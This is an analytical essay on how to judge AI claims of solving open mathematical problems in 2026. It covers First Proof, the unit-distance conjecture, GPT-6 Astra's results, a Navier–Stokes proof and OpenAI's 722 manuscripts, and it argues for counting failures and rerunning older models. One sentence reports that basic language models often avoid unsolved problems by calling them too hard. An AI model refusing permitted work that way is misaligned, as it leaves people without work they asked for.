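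The organisers would also publish the permitted axioms, normally Lean's standard three, and accept only proofs that pass Comparator with its second checker switched on. If a problem asks for an answer, the model should have to find it, and a person should check that the answer isn't just the question restated.

Every model would then get the same problems, tools and budget. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) allows each model $300 per problem. ProofBench, a private set of 100 undergraduate and graduate problems that Epoch AI tracks, allows up to 40 turns. As with other tests, scores at several limits, such as $10, $100 and $1,000, are more informative than a score at only one.

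The developer must report every attempt, including failures and abandoned runs, along with any human hints. A system with a 2% chance of solving each of 500 problems will solve about ten. If the developer publishes only those proofs, the system will look far more capable than it is. Lean can confirm that the proofs are correct, but readers need the full record to see that about 490 other attempts failed.

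To support a claim of a breakthrough, a new model would then have to solve clearly more problems than the earlier trend predicts, with the same budget as before and on statements that neither model has seen.

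## New mathematical results as evidence

The most common objection to mathematical benchmarks is that the solutions may be in a model's training data. Open problems avoid this objection because nobody has solved them before. But each success shows only that a model solved a problem once, not how often this would happen or why.

A solved problem's value as evidence of progress depends on whether the solution is correct and new, how much people helped, how many problems the developer tried, what the attempts cost, and whether an earlier model could have done the same. Mathematicians, helped by Lean, can judge whether the solution is correct and new. Outsiders can rarely find out the rest unless the developer tells them.

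It is easy to mistake a known result for a new one. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, it had found ten existing papers and no new proofs. Bloom, whose website lists Erdős's problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation".

### First Proof

First Proof settles several of these questions in advance. Its organisers, eleven research mathematicians, use problems that came up in research and have unpublished solutions. A model can't have seen the answers, though the problems aren't strictly open because they have already been solved. For the first round, in February 2026, the organisers encrypted the solutions and gave participants a week to solve ten problems.

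The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, confidently produced proofs for all ten First Proof problems, but only two held up. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes OpenAI's run of an unreleased model on the same problems. After consulting experts, OpenAI thought at least five of the proofs, and later six, were probably right, though mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one of the six. The rules barred people from contributing mathematical ideas, yet OpenAI's model had worked alongside human mathematicians. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired". The gap between two and six could therefore come from a better model or from human help.

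The second round, in June, had stricter rules and allowed only publicly available models. OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to take part. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade the proofs, and accepted any whose flaws were minor and easy to fix. A few answers were borderline, so the scores are ranges. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems. The best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven.

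Both systems used the same ChatGPT model at their core, but the Swiss-Danish system could also consult a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck. About two of its solutions therefore came from the harness and the extra models, nearly as many as public models appear to have gained since February.

That gain, from two problems to four or five, is weak evidence. The two rounds used different problems, and nobody adjusted them to be equally hard. Even if the problems had been equally hard, chance could explain the difference. If seven correct answers were scattered at random over 20 problems, five or more would fall in the second ten about one time in six. Running GPT-5.2 Pro on the June problems would have been a much better comparison.

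### The unit-distance conjecture

Suppose you place some points on a flat surface and want as many pairs as possible to be the same distance apart. About 80 years ago, Erdős conjectured that a particular kind of arrangement was essentially the best. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a better one.

The result was correct and new. Daniel Litt, a mathematician whom OpenAI asked to check the proof, called it the only interesting result AI had produced autonomously so far. In a commentary OpenAI requested, Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to its standard. People helped present the result. The computer scientist Cal Newport, whom Marcus quotes in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, says mathematicians found the counterexample in a long transcript of the model's reasoning and rewrote it as a shorter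 proof.

Bloom, who read the model's full output, suggested that it succeeded because it tried to disprove the conjecture, while most people who had worked on the problem believed Erdős and tried to prove it. The model kept extending known techniques where a person might have thought the effort a waste of time. This persistence is a strength, but Bloom's explanation also means the problem may have been easier than its age implies.

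OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had tried. In Marcus's words, "we have a numerator but not a denominator". Erik Hoel argued in The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* that OpenAI also had no control, because it needed to show that earlier models couldn't do the same before it could call the new one a step up. The mathematician Xiao Ma had already got GPT-5.5 Pro, which anyone could use, to reproduce the disproof. Ma told the model that a disproof was known, asked for a few profound ideas, and then had it expand on one of them. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that the new model made such discoveries easier.

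Telling the model that a disproof existed revealed both which direction to try and that the problem was within reach. The direction was probably a smaller hint than it seems. People had been misled about it for decades, but a developer can have a model try both directions for about twice the compute, as OpenAI did with the Navier–Stokes problem in September.

Knowing that a problem is within reach is worth more, because otherwise someone has to pay for attempts at hundreds of problems that the model may not solve. That knowledge may also keep the model from giving up. Howlett notes that a basic language model often avoids an unsolved problem by calling it too hard. However, a developer can give similar encouragement without knowing the answer. In the prompt for its October results, OpenAI told the model to resolve each problem fully even if it was "open".

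The choice of idea could have been the largest hint. If Ma knew the published proof, he could have picked the idea that led to it. Hoel suggests that a program could have the model pursue every idea in turn. That is plausible, but it would be a different experiment. Ma's result is good evidence that GPT-5.5 Pro could carry out the argument once someone gave it the right idea, but much weaker evidence that the model would have found the disproof by itself.

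### Ten results and a fixed list

By the start of August, OpenAI had published ten more results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. They included a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which answered a central open question in the study of symmetry. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model generated the arguments and that staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs in Lean.

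OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost only about $2,000 at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous model. This seems to be a total for all ten problems, but Willison (2026) takes it as a limit for each. He also notes that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving them, though Brown acknowledged that there were some.

Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that soon afterwards, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, used in their ordinary chat interfaces, also proved that non-sofic groups exist. Zvi infers that existing models could already solve some open problems that nobody had thought to give them. If so, a burst of new results may come partly from people giving models more problems to solve. This would also fit Astra's ECI score, which was close to the trend.

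FrontierMath Erdős fixes its list of 68 open problems beforehand, so failures are counted as well as successes. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two, and the other models tested solved none. Across all its attempts, Astra reportedly solved five, the number in the headline of 快科技's *OpenAI史上最强！GPT-6一天攻破5道至今未解数学难题* (2026). Both counts could be accurate, but only the first can be compared with other models' scores, because those models had the same budget.

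Astra solved two of the 68 problems, a rate of 3%, but with so few successes the true rate could be from 0.4% to 10%. Its lead over any one of the other models is also uncertain. If an older model were as good as Astra and the two models solved two problems between them, Astra would solve both about a quarter of the time. For now, the list is more useful as a baseline for later models.

### Navier–Stokes

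The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The official description lists four possible answers, labeled A to D. Proving A or B would show that smooth flow persists, and proving C or D would show that it can break down.

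On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of statements C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. In the proof, a smooth force sets a resting fluid in motion. A vortex then shrinks and spins faster until its speed grows without limit in finite time, while its total energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra translated the argument into Lean, and outsiders can check the result with Comparator.

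When OpenAI announced its 166-page proof, the Clay Institute had not accepted it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Two weeks later, mathematicians still believed the proof was technically correct but found it very hard to learn from, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

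The result was new, but it depended heavily on earlier work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to combine an infinite series of smooth solutions into one that breaks down. Their method left the force too irregular for the prize problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes making the force smooth as the remaining obstacle. Experts had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to be solved, so the solution was probably closer than the problem's fame suggests.

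OpenAI's agents also had some help from people. The company began the work after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. It gave groups of agents different versions of each problem. When one group solved a related question about fluids without friction, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. No source suggests that people supplied the mathematical ideas, but staff made several decisions about where to search.

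The rumour turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a related problem with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI says nobody on its side, human or AI, saw their work before publication. It can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

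In this case, the number of problems attempted is partly known. OpenAI tried all six open Millennium problems and a few others, and solved one of the six, Navier–Stokes. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens in total, about 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. The largest group had around 10,000 agents and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the cost at several million dollars.

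The budget makes it hard to credit the new model alone. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, Brown said Astra had solved no Millennium problems, but the company hadn't spent much on each attempt. The September effort probably cost at least a thousand times as much as an August solution. OpenAI describes the new model as significantly more capable than Astra, but it hasn't reported giving Astra the same budget. Buckmaster and Alpöge's result also suggests that experts could get close to the solution with other models.

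### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, according to its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They cover 372 families of results, where a family can include several proofs of the same discovery. The most striking claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of efficient computation, and a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Mint reports that when the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz suggested in August that AI might one day solve the Unique Games Conjecture, a colleague thought she was joking.

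Some of the results had much better support than others. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 of the 372 results, about a third, had Lean proofs at release. OpenAI has added more since, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. According to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs.

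The results without Lean proofs deserve more caution than an ordinary mathematics paper, because OpenAI selected them from very many attempts. Suppose a model correctly solves 200 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but false proof for another 80. False proofs then make up only 2% of the attempts but 29% of the apparent successes. The real share could be much lower, since the model checks its own work extensively.

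Zvi argues that mathematicians would have found far more errors by now if the checking were poor. This is somewhat reassuring, but many of the papers are over 100 pages long, and a typical proof takes half a year or more to review. The independent advisory group OpenAI consulted said the release included solutions to hundreds of open questions, but it hasn't endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

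OpenAI disclosed more than it had in May or August. It said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that most results came from one fixed procedure, with exceptions including the Riemann result. OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families.

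OpenAI didn't name the model or list the problems the model failed to solve. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company also didn't disclose the prompts or the computing power used on each problem. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people should treat this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

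Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, objects that outsiders know nothing about the model's design, training or failure rate. He is largely right about the first two. The failure rate is partly known, since 372 of about 4,000 is a success rate of roughly 9%. That figure is imprecise because OpenAI chose which results were worth publishing and a family isn't always one problem. Marcus thinks the system could be a legitimate step towards AGI, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that works only in mathematics. We can't tell which from the release, because it covers only mathematics and closely related fields.

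Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Terence Tao responded to the way OpenAI published the results by sharing a statement from a group of mathematicians. The mathematicians called the release a show of power rather than scholarship and urged researchers to stop working with the company. Their statement, which Tao may not fully agree with, criticizes OpenAI's conduct and is not evidence that the proofs are wrong.

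A few weeks later, OpenAI claimed three more results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind hundreds of papers on how hard some problems are for computers. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, the disproof still needs confirmation.

### What reruns would establish

Publishing only a model's successes makes it look more capable than it is, and testing an older model on only those problems can be just as misleading. A model with a 1% chance of solving each of 500 open problems will solve about five. Suppose it solves exactly five, and the developer gives those five to an older model that is equally capable. The older model also has a 1% chance on each problem, so it will fail all five 95% of the time. The developer could then truthfully report that the older model solved none of them. But the new model would usually fail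 all five too if it started again, because it solved them by luck the first time. The older model's failures are therefore weak evidence of progress unless the new model can repeat its successes.

The table shows three extreme outcomes when each model makes one fresh attempt at the five problems with the same prompts and budget.

| New model, second time | Older model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
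| Solves 0 | Solves 0 | The first successes came from luck and many attempts |
| Solves 5 | Solves 5 | The problems were already within reach, but nobody had asked |
| Solves 5 | Solves 0 | The new model is better at these problems |

Real results would be less tidy, and one failure on a single problem is weak evidence that a model can't solve it. An older model would have to fail a particular problem 59 times in a row to show with 95% confidence that its chance of solving it is less than 5%. At $2,000 an attempt, that would cost $118,000.

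It is usually better to run both models once on all 500 problems, including the ones the new model failed. Neither model then benefits from the selection, so the counts can be compared directly. Solving 25 problems against 5 would be far beyond chance, but 8 against 5 wouldn't be. Repeating the comparison at several computing budgets would show whether the older model only needed more.

An equal-budget rerun of Navier–Stokes would cost millions of dollars, but rerunning the October problems would be much cheaper. At an average of three hours each, one attempt at all 372 would take about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro. There is already a hint of what such a test might find, because Zvi quotes a user who says that agents running Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had solved some of the problems before OpenAI's release. These agents couldn't have benefited from knowing that OpenAI had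 succeeded, but the user doesn't say how many they solved.

Only OpenAI can run the full comparison, because outsiders don't have the list of failures. It could give Astra all 4,000 problems with the same prompt and budget. If Astra solved 300 of them, most of the October results would reflect the size of the effort. If it solved 30, that would be strong evidence of a jump in mathematical ability within weeks.

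Reruns also need models that have no web access and whose training ended before the solutions came out. GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi discusses in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has been publicly available since November. If its training data included the October papers, its success on the same problems could come from memory.
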